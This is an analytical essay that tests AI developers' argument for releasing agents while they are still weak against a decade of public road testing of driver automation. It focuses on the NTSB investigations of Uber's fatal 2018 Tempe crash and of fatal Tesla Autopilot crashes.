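# Public testing of driver-assistance and self-driving cars as a precedent for releasing AI agents

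## The car programmes and the argument for releasing AI agents early

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running code, browsing the web or buying things. The agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025 had its own computer, and *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. Developers released agents to the public while they still made frequent mistakes, and defended this partly on grounds of safety. Their release-while-weak argument is that failures do little harm while agents are weak, so it is better to meet the problems now than to meet them first in a system powerful enough to do serious damage. The closest thing to a trial of this idea is the experience of carmakers and technology companies, which have been putting unfinished driving automation on public roads since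 the mid-2010s.

### The argument in its proponents' words

Anthropic made the case for early release in October 2024, when it launched a version of its model Claude that could view screenshots of a computer, move the cursor, click and type. By the company's own account, the system was weak. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75% and the next-best AI model scored 7.7%. Claude could not yet drag or zoom. While staff were recording demonstrations, it once clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage, and another time left a coding task to look through photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic called the release a public beta, meaning that ordinary customers would help test unfinished software by using it.

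Anthropic assigns its models AI Safety Levels, which rise with the harm a model could help cause and determine the safeguards it needs. This version of Claude needed only level 2, the baseline. Later models might need level 3 or 4 because they posed catastrophic risks, and the ability to operate a computer might make those risks worse. Anthropic therefore judged it likely better to introduce that ability right away and "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high".

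OpenAI had been making a similar argument for longer. About two years after it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, in part because the misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to deploy "less powerful versions of the technology" along the way, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It also argued that a gradual arrival would give policymakers and the public time to adapt and write rules.

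By 2025 the company was calling this practice iterative deployment, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied it to a view about how AI develops. OpenAI once expected AGI to come as a sudden jump, which gave it reason to treat its existing systems with more caution than their apparent power called for. It did so with GPT-2, which it held back at first for fear of malicious uses. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied the idea to agents when ChatGPT agent came out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, he thought it important "to begin learning from contact with reality" and advised users to give the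 agent only the access it needed for the task.

### The argument step by step

Neither company lays its reasoning out formally. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Developers will build agents much more capable than today's, and the failures of those agents could do far more harm.
2. Today's agents are weak, so their failures cost little.
3. Public use exposes failures that a developer's own tests miss.
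4. Developers, users and regulators learn from those failures and change designs, habits and rules accordingly.
5. What they learn still applies to the more capable agents that come later.

Conclusion: developers should release agents early, while they are weak, and should not wait until they are strong.

The claim about public use and testing probably has the best support. When Anthropic prepared a version of Claude that works inside the Chrome browser, its main worry was prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that the agent follows them. The company explained in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that its own tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. Attackers also keep inventing new methods, which a fixed set of tests cannot include. This evidence concerns finding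 failures, and the developers have offered much less evidence on whether users and regulators then draw the right lesson from them.

Whether an agent's failures do little harm depends on when it is released. Anthropic's reasoning in 2024 relied on its models needing only level 2 safeguards. Seven months later, in May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under level 3 safeguards, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stronger protections. *Activating ASL-3 protections* presents the change as a precaution and a chance to refine the protections before they became necessary. Even so, it was only a short time before Anthropic could no longer say with confidence that its best model needed only level 2 safeguards. A developer that relies on this argument needs to know when failures will no longer do little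 harm, and this may be hard to tell at the time.

In 2023 OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it listed alternatives such as releasing a model into a constrained environment, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing only the tools that the AI had developed. OpenAI also cautioned that what it learns from one model, or from one way of training, can guide its work on later systems but cannot settle questions about them. This matters for agents because the habits a user learns while supervising a clumsy agent may be wrong for a skilled one.

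Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the 2025 statement on different grounds. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection is about the burden of proof, which the argument for early release leaves open. The value of learning from failure is a reason to release a system to some people, but it does not settle how widely to release it or how much evidence of safety to require first.

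Anthropic began its Chrome pilot with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and promised to widen access as its defences improved. In its own tests, deliberate attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic wanted the success rate much closer to zero before a general release. The argument for releasing an agent to every customer also supports a pilot of this size, which exposes only a small fraction of them to the risks.

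### Why cars are the obvious test

On October 14, 2015, Tesla sent a software update to as many as 60,000 Model S owners. It added Autopilot, a feature that let the car steer itself within a motorway lane and match its speed to the surrounding traffic, as CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015) described. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that "we still think of it as a public beta" and asked people to be quite careful, according to VentureBeat's *Tesla Autopilot*. Nine years later, Anthropic also called computer use a public beta.

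Tesla also expected mileage to play a large part in achieving autonomy. In *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, it told customers that its features needed their active supervision, and that full autonomy would require regulators' approval and billions of miles of experience showing reliability far beyond a human driver's.

Weak autonomy in cars has been in public use for a decade and is unusually well documented. People have died, including a pedestrian whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, has published long inquiries into individual crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, monitors automated vehicles through a crash-reporting order called the Standing General Order. The companies also released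 their systems in quite different ways, which makes some comparison possible. OpenAI says it draws on the layered approach to safety used in autonomous vehicles, aerospace and nuclear power. Cars and software agents differ in ways that limit what one can show about the other, but it is hard to think of another consumer technology with a longer record of this kind.

### Who has to watch the road

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, defined by the standards body SAE International. For judging a release, the most useful information in a level is who must watch the road.

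At **Level 2**, or partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road at all times and is responsible. A public chart from SAE International (2021) tells people using such features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The regulator, NHTSA, describes the driver's role in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor."

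In **Level 4**, or high automation, the car does all the driving within set limits and needs no human ready to take over. In Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must take over when it asks. Level 5 removes the limits on place and conditions. Levels 3 and 5 play little part in the history of Tesla, Uber and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project.

A Level 2 feature could finish a hundred trips without help and would still be Level 2 as long as its maker required the driver to watch, so the level doesn't measure skill. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that levels describe features rather than whole cars, and a feature may be switched off or unavailable at any moment.

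Test cars fit the scheme awkwardly. A company building a Level 4 system may still seat a vehicle operator behind the wheel, a trained employee who takes over when the system fails. Uber did this in Arizona. It wanted a car that would eventually need no operator, but until then the safety of each trip depended heavily on a person paying attention, much as it does at Level 2, except that the person was an employee rather than a customer. Less than five months before the Tempe death, Uber went from two people per car to one, while GM's Cruise, a competitor, used two, as Fortune (2019) reported.

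A system's **operational design domain** is the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours for which its maker designed it. Newly Possible gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. A **geofence** is a software boundary outside which the system will not operate. If a company only defines the design domain in the owner's manual, the driver can ignore it, but a geofence removes that choice.

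Early versions of Autopilot did not effectively stop drivers from using it outside the conditions it was designed for. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concluded that Autopilot's design permitted the driver to use it "in ways inconsistent with guidance and warnings from the manufacturer". The NTSB asked carmakers to prevent drivers from activating automation in situations it was not designed for. The European Transport Safety Council publicised this recommendation in *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* (2017).

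### Four programmes, four release designs

No US agency approves driver-assistance software before a carmaker sells it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, as NHTSA explains to buyers, and states decide whether companies may test driverless cars on their streets. Federal rules also required little of testers. In its report on Uber, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB noted that some states had written their own requirements because there were no federal safety regulations. According to NHTSA's reply (2020), the board recommended that the agency require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which had been voluntary.

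| Programme | Start | Who supervised | Where it worked | Who had to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot (Level 2) | October 2015 | The customer | Meant for motorways, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere | Nobody in advance; Tesla certified its own cars |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving beta (Level 2) | October 2020 | The customer | City streets, without city-by-city limits | Nobody in advance; Tesla chose which customers received it |
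| Uber test cars (aiming at Level 4) | 2016 in Pittsburgh, 2017 in Tempe | Paid vehicle operators: two per car, then one | Set test routes | No federal approval; Arizona did not review the safety of test programmes beforehand |
| Waymo driverless service (Level 4) | October 2020 for the general public, near Phoenix | Vehicle operators during testing, then nobody in the car | Geofenced service areas | Arizona accepted the company's own certification; California required permits from two state agencies |

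Tesla's two programmes relied on people who had bought a car to supervise it, and no official reviewed the arrangement first. Waymo removed the supervisor, but only in areas it had already tested with trained staff, and in California only after the state had agreed. Uber's programme was smaller than any of these and used employees, which seems more cautious than Tesla's approach, but how cautious it was in practice depended on what the company did to keep its operators attentive.

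AI agents fall at different points in the same table. Anthropic's computer use beta was most like Autopilot, since the customer supervised and could use the system with almost any software. ChatGPT agent also left the user, not OpenAI, responsible if something went wrong or sensitive data leaked, The Decoder noted. The Chrome pilot was closer to the other end of the table. Anthropic limited the number of users and blocked the agent from whole categories of website, including financial services, which is about as close to a geofence as a browser allows. The user still supervised, and the agent asked permission before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data.

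## Uber's test vehicle and the death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the vehicle operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB had the car's sensor logs and video of the driver's seat, so it could reconstruct the approach almost second by second.

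Uber took other precautions besides paying its supervisors. Vasquez had completed a three-week training programme, and the software would switch on only along routes Uber had already mapped.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown) to judge whether it would get in the car's way. It usually assigned the object a goal based on its class. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it.

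The software predicted paths poorly for anything that was hard to classify. Each time an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict a crossing from the person's speed if it kept classing them as a pedestrian, but it never classed Herzberg as one.

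| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, with no history to go on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
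| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | None | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

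The car's radar detected Herzberg from 350 feet away. For more than four seconds, the software detected an object that was crossing the road but kept predicting that it would stand still or travel alongside the car. The car travelled at about 44 mph for most of the time between detection and impact, and hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB did not record why Uber's software discarded the tracking history. The rules about goals are easier to understand, since most vehicles do follow their lanes. But the software made no allowance for jaywalking, even though Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-block, and its training course used motorised dummies to teach them to watch for this. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Public testing had therefore exposed the hazard, and Uber had responded by training the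 operators without changing the software. This complicates the argument that developers learn from early release, because a developer can observe a problem many times and still rely on the human supervisor to handle it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian was crossing mid-block. Uber then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018. That version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Uber ran this simulation of its own software, but the result suggests that the company was able to fix the problem.

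### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. When the software detected an emergency, it held back from braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second.

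Uber disabled automated braking because of false alarms. Developmental software often detects hazards that do not exist, and braking violently for each of them is also dangerous. Fortune (2019) reported the early federal finding that Uber had done this to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The worry had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say whether sudden braking contributed to those collisions.

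If the hazard was still there after one second, the software checked whether its maximum permitted braking would prevent the collision. If so, it braked; otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In Tempe, the software calculated that braking would not prevent the collision, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

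Within the software's braking limits, braking immediately instead of losing a second would have made the impact slower but probably not prevented it. The software could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. The larger failure was in the preceding four seconds, when the software predicted the wrong path. The NTSB accepted that a momentary suppression of braking could be technically reasonable in a system that was expected to make errors. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that would not brake just to make a crash less severe, because together they left almost everything to the operator.

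Uber later removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, so the result does not show that the original fear was groundless.

### The Volvo's own brakes

The car had a system that might have saved Herzberg. Volvo fits the XC90 with City Safety, which warns the driver of an impending collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and brakes if the driver does not respond. City Safety was active when a person drove the car but was off whenever Uber's software was in control.

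Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching off the car's automatic emergency braking. Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's braking command over the other's if it received both. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so switching it off broke no rule.

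Volvo then simulated what City Safety would have done. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, changing her walking speed and crossing angle. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17, usually because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had a stake in the result, and its model assumed perfectly working sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also staged the crash on a closed course, with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

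In Volvo's simulation, City Safety applied the brakes 1.4 seconds before impact. That was only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so much of City Safety's advantage seems to have come from braking hard as soon as it detected the danger. Uber had replaced City Safety, a production system, with an experimental one that was in some respects less capable. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on how to rank the two systems' commands, and it now kept City Safety on.

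### One operator and a camera that nobody checked

Uber was relying on Vasquez because City Safety was off and the software's own braking was restricted. Its procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet. They also banned phones.

Before leaving the garage, Vasquez placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console. Records from the streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The NTSB found from the cabin video that she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, during her first loop of the route, on the section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.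 She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB thought she would have avoided Herzberg if she had been watching the road. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead and no obstruction between them. Stopping would have taken 2.1 seconds of full braking, which left an attentive driver 1.9 seconds to notice her and react. A driver who spotted her as early as the radar did would have had 3.5 seconds.

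The NTSB attributed the distraction to automation complacency. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and research in aviation and other industries has found that people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing little to counter this well-known effect.

Uber used to send two people out in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat beside them and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Vasquez had started her training as the second person and switched to working alone in October 2017. After the change, the only person watching the road had to look away from time to time to use the tablet. A second person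 could also have spotted hazards and would have made it much harder for the person at the wheel to watch television.

Uber could have discovered the phone use from its own video. It told investigators that managers made random checks, but it could not document how often, and it conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Even so, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Under Uber's policy, using a phone while operating a vehicle was a critical infraction punishable by dismissal. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

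Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. Uber had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez under it, even after the crash.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a concurring statement that Uber had become complacent too, and had dropped the second person because the software was performing so well. If he is right, the absence of accidents weakened both Vasquez's attention to the road and Uber's supervision of Vasquez.

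### What the map and the training could not do

The geofence worked as Uber intended. The car was on a mapped 11.2-mile loop, at a permitted speed and in permitted weather, and Uber had not restricted testing at night. But a geofence does not protect against hazards inside its boundary that the software cannot handle. Uber's boundary included an urban road with a 45 mph limit, where people sometimes crossed on foot.

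Vasquez's training also covered jaywalkers, which trainees practised for with simulated ones on a closed course. They had to pass written and driving tests, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge or experience as a factor in the crash. Vasquez knew how to respond but was not watching the road when she needed to act. Such training could not keep someone attentive months later on a route where nothing usually happened.

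After the crash, Uber's changes focused on keeping its test drivers attentive. It put two people back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It restarted testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### The NTSB's findings and what became of them

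The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It said that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state required little more than a person who could direct the car if necessary. A March 2018 order required a written safety statement only from companies testing with nobody in the car, so Uber did not have to submit one.

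The board made six recommendations. The statuses below come from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require companies testing automated driving on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
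| NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including the safeguards for keeping operators attentive | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts review applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures | Closed, December 2020 |
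| Uber's self-driving division | Finish building a safety management system, a company-wide set of policies and checks for controlling risk | Closed, April 2024 |

More than six years after the NTSB's report, neither the federal regulator, NHTSA, nor Arizona had satisfied the board. In March 2020, NHTSA said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate their safety reports, and that it considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest route to transparency and safety. It promised to look again once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to rate its response as acceptable. The lack of agreed measures made the reports hard to grade, but it was a weaker reason not to require them. When the NTSB finished its investigation, 16 developers had voluntarily submitted a report, while 62 held permits to test in California.

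### Who was to blame

Marc Green, a writer on human error who has also worked as an expert witness, agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. Vasquez was on her 73rd circuit of the same monotonous road, and *Death By Uber 4* argues that nobody could have stayed focused for that long, so her loss of vigilance was a normal response to the job Uber had given her. Green writes that Uber "set Ms. Vasquez up to fail". In his view, the company chose to remove the second person and leave the video unreviewed, though it had plenty of time and money to choose differently.

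Green suspects that the NTSB follows a transport-safety convention of calling the last event before a crash its probable cause and everything earlier a contributing factor. He thinks the agency applied the convention inconsistently, because Herzberg's walk into the car's path was just as close in time to the crash but is listed only as a contributing factor. The software's failure to identify her is not listed at all. He also objects that the term "automation complacency" presents a predictable effect of the task as a flaw in the operator's mind.

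By regulation the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and the law bars using its reports in civil suits for damages. Green argues, plausibly, that most readers will still take a "probable cause" to be the culprit. But the board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, so in practice it treated the crash much as Green would, as a problem in the conditions of the work.

Green's claim that the lapse was inevitable is harder to accept in full. People's attention does drift when they monitor a reliable machine, but Vasquez set up her phone before the trip began and streamed a programme throughout, against a rule she had been taught. Green disputes this, citing her account that she was using the messaging app Slack for work, but the streaming records are evidence against it. The 18 other violations partly support him. Uber found them with very little checking, so the true number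 was probably higher, and a problem that common is hard to blame on one person's character. Uber should have expected a lapse like this, though I would not call it inevitable.

Green also contends that most drivers, even with their eyes on the road, would have hit Herzberg, because she was wearing dark clothes at night and nobody expects a pedestrian to walk out there. He considers the police's visibility test flawed. An officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in similar clothing from 637 feet, but that doesn't show much about what a driver at 44 mph would see when not expecting anyone. The NTSB's calculation leaves a margin of about two to four seconds, which is enough for an alert driver but not comfortable. If Green is right about this, the case against Uber is stronger, because its design depended on a human intervening, and that would probably have failed even if the driver had been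 watching the road.

Sources also disagree about whether Vasquez was entitled to a warning. Green and *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, both treat the car as Level 3, which would have entitled her to a timely warning. The article also questions whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB described the system's intended level as 4, and Uber's procedures told operators to intervene without waiting to be asked. Vasquez's experience may nevertheless have taught her to expect an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash itself came far too late.

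### The plea, the decision on Uber and the sale

Prosecutors considered Uber's criminal liability first. Maricopa County's prosecutors, whose jurisdiction includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. On March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), sent back her decision that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Polk made the decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

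Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023) and BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

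Aurora (2020), a self-driving start-up, announced on December 7, 2020 that it was acquiring Uber's self-driving division. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake, or 40% counting the shares of the division's employees and investors. BusinessLIVE puts the price at $4 billion, probably because Aurora was valued at $10 billion and 40% of that is $4 billion. Uber had told the NTSB in May 2019 that it would need four to five years to put its safety management system fully in place. Aurora announced the acquisition 19 months later.

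## Tesla Autopilot and the customer as supervisor

Uber could train its vehicle operators, ban them from using phones and film them at work, but it failed to keep Vasquez's eyes on the road. Tesla gave much the same job of supervising the car to anyone who bought one with Autopilot. To keep drivers attentive, it relied on instructions in the owner's manual and a check that they were touching the steering wheel. On March 23, 2018, five days after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier on a California highway and killed its owner, who had probably been playing a game on his phone.

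### How Autopilot worked and how it checked the driver

Autopilot had separate features for speed control and steering, which Tesla called Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer. A driver using the cruise control could also turn on Autosteer wherever the system detected lane markings.

NTSB investigators divided Tesla's limits on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the software enforced, and soft ones, which were only advice. The software required a fastened seat belt, capped the cruising speed at 45 mph when it could not detect the speed limit, and required the driver to touch the wheel from time to time. The advice was in the owner's manual, whose ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and four cautions. In it, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways with entry and exit ramps and to keep their hands on the wheel at all times.

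The software checked for the driver's hands by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand was enough. If the system detected no torque, it displayed a message, sounded a chime, sounded a louder chime, and displayed a final message. It then slowed the car to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. Drivers could restart the sequence as often as they liked by touching the wheel.

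In the software of early 2016, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel when the car was travelling above 45 mph. At lower speeds it appeared only on some curves. A United Nations rule for Europe, due to take effect in 2018, would require the system to warn drivers after 15 seconds and switch off after a minute. Even with a shorter interval, the system would not have detected where the driver was looking, which is why the NTSB called steering-wheel torque "a poor surrogate" for attention.

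Tesla could have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, because the car already identified the type of road from its GPS position and map data. The software used this information to limit speed, but not to decide whether Autopilot should be available. It allowed up to 5 mph above the speed limit on roads without a central divider, and up to 90 mph on divided highways.

Tesla argued that design limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver determines where it is acceptable to use it, according to *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt's (2019) testimony to the US Senate as NTSB chairman. This is consistent with the definition of Level 2, which makes the driver responsible throughout. But Tesla had listed the roads for which Autopilot was unsuitable, and other carmakers restricted their systems to divided highways with controlled access, according to Krisher (2022), in *An investigation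 into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*.

### Williston, Florida, 2016

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown, 40, was driving a Model S on US Highway 27A near Williston. The road had a median, but side roads and driveways opened directly onto the highway, so it was not the type the manual recommended. Brown had set the cruise control to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes, and the car passed under its trailer, which tore off the roof and killed him.

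The car's data contained no sign that the automation had detected the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Its automatic emergency braking was designed to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not ones crossing it. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said that the emergency braking in their models up to 2016 could handle crossing traffic. A road with entry and exit ramps has no crossing traffic, so the advice in the manual protected drivers from a hazard that the car could not detect.

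Nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB calculated that Brown and the lorry driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Brown did not brake or steer. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, and it had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It had displayed its first warning message seven times and gone on to the first chime six times. It had also detected his hands seven times, which suggests that he touched the wheel mainly to silence the warnings. If so, he had learned to do what the software required, which was much less than the manual required.

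The investigators found no evidence that Brown was using a phone or laptop when he crashed, though damage made two of the devices hard to examine. They could not determine why he was inattentive. They attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's overreliance on automation, which Autopilot's design allowed. Brown's family said they did not blame the car, Good Morning America reported.

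The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to keep each system within the conditions it was designed for and to find a better way to detect whether the driver is engaged. Christopher Hart, a board member, added that carmakers were repeating an early mistake of aviation by introducing automation "because we can". He thought few owners read the manual and some who did would still experiment to find the car's limits.

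Tesla had already changed the software in September 2016. On Tesla's preferred roads, the new version gave its first warning after two or three minutes at speeds above 45 mph, and after ten minutes at lower speeds. A driver who got three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. The change made the warnings harder to ignore, but Tesla still measured torque and let drivers use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

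### Mountain View, California, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Model X south in a carpool lane on US Highway 101. Ahead of him, an exit ramp split off to the left, leaving a paved triangle between the ramp and the main lanes, with a concrete barrier at its far end. About seven seconds before impact, Autopilot began steering left, out of the lane and into this triangle.

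After moving out from behind a slower vehicle, the car accelerated. *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) recounts that the car's speed rose from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds, with no braking or attempt to steer away. One possible cause was the poor condition of the line separating the lane from the triangle. The car also failed to react to the barrier and gave no warning as it approached. This surprised Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*, who thought the radar must have sensed the metal cushion at the barrier's end.

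Huang looked much more attentive than Brown by Tesla's measure, which was torque on the steering wheel. In almost 19 minutes on Autopilot, he received two visual alerts and one audible one. In the last minute the system detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds, though not in the final six, according to KQED. Yet NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes his lack of response to distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and to overreliance on Autopilot. His injuries were worse because the state had not repaired the barrier's cushion after a previous crash wrecked it.

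Beene and Levin (2020) reported from the board's hearing, in *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*, that Huang's car had veered towards this barrier before. He still let Autopilot drive past the same spot, where he later died. Early release is supposed to teach users through harmless failures like the earlier veering, but that experience did not make him watchful enough.

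The board addressed its new recommendations to regulators, phone makers and employers. It still wanted Tesla to make the changes it had requested in 2017. Without better safeguards, it expected drivers to keep misusing Autopilot and said "the risk for future crashes will remain", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. By November 2019, the other five carmakers had described what they were doing about both requests. Sumwalt told the Senate that Tesla was the only one of the six that had not officially replied to the request about driver monitoring.

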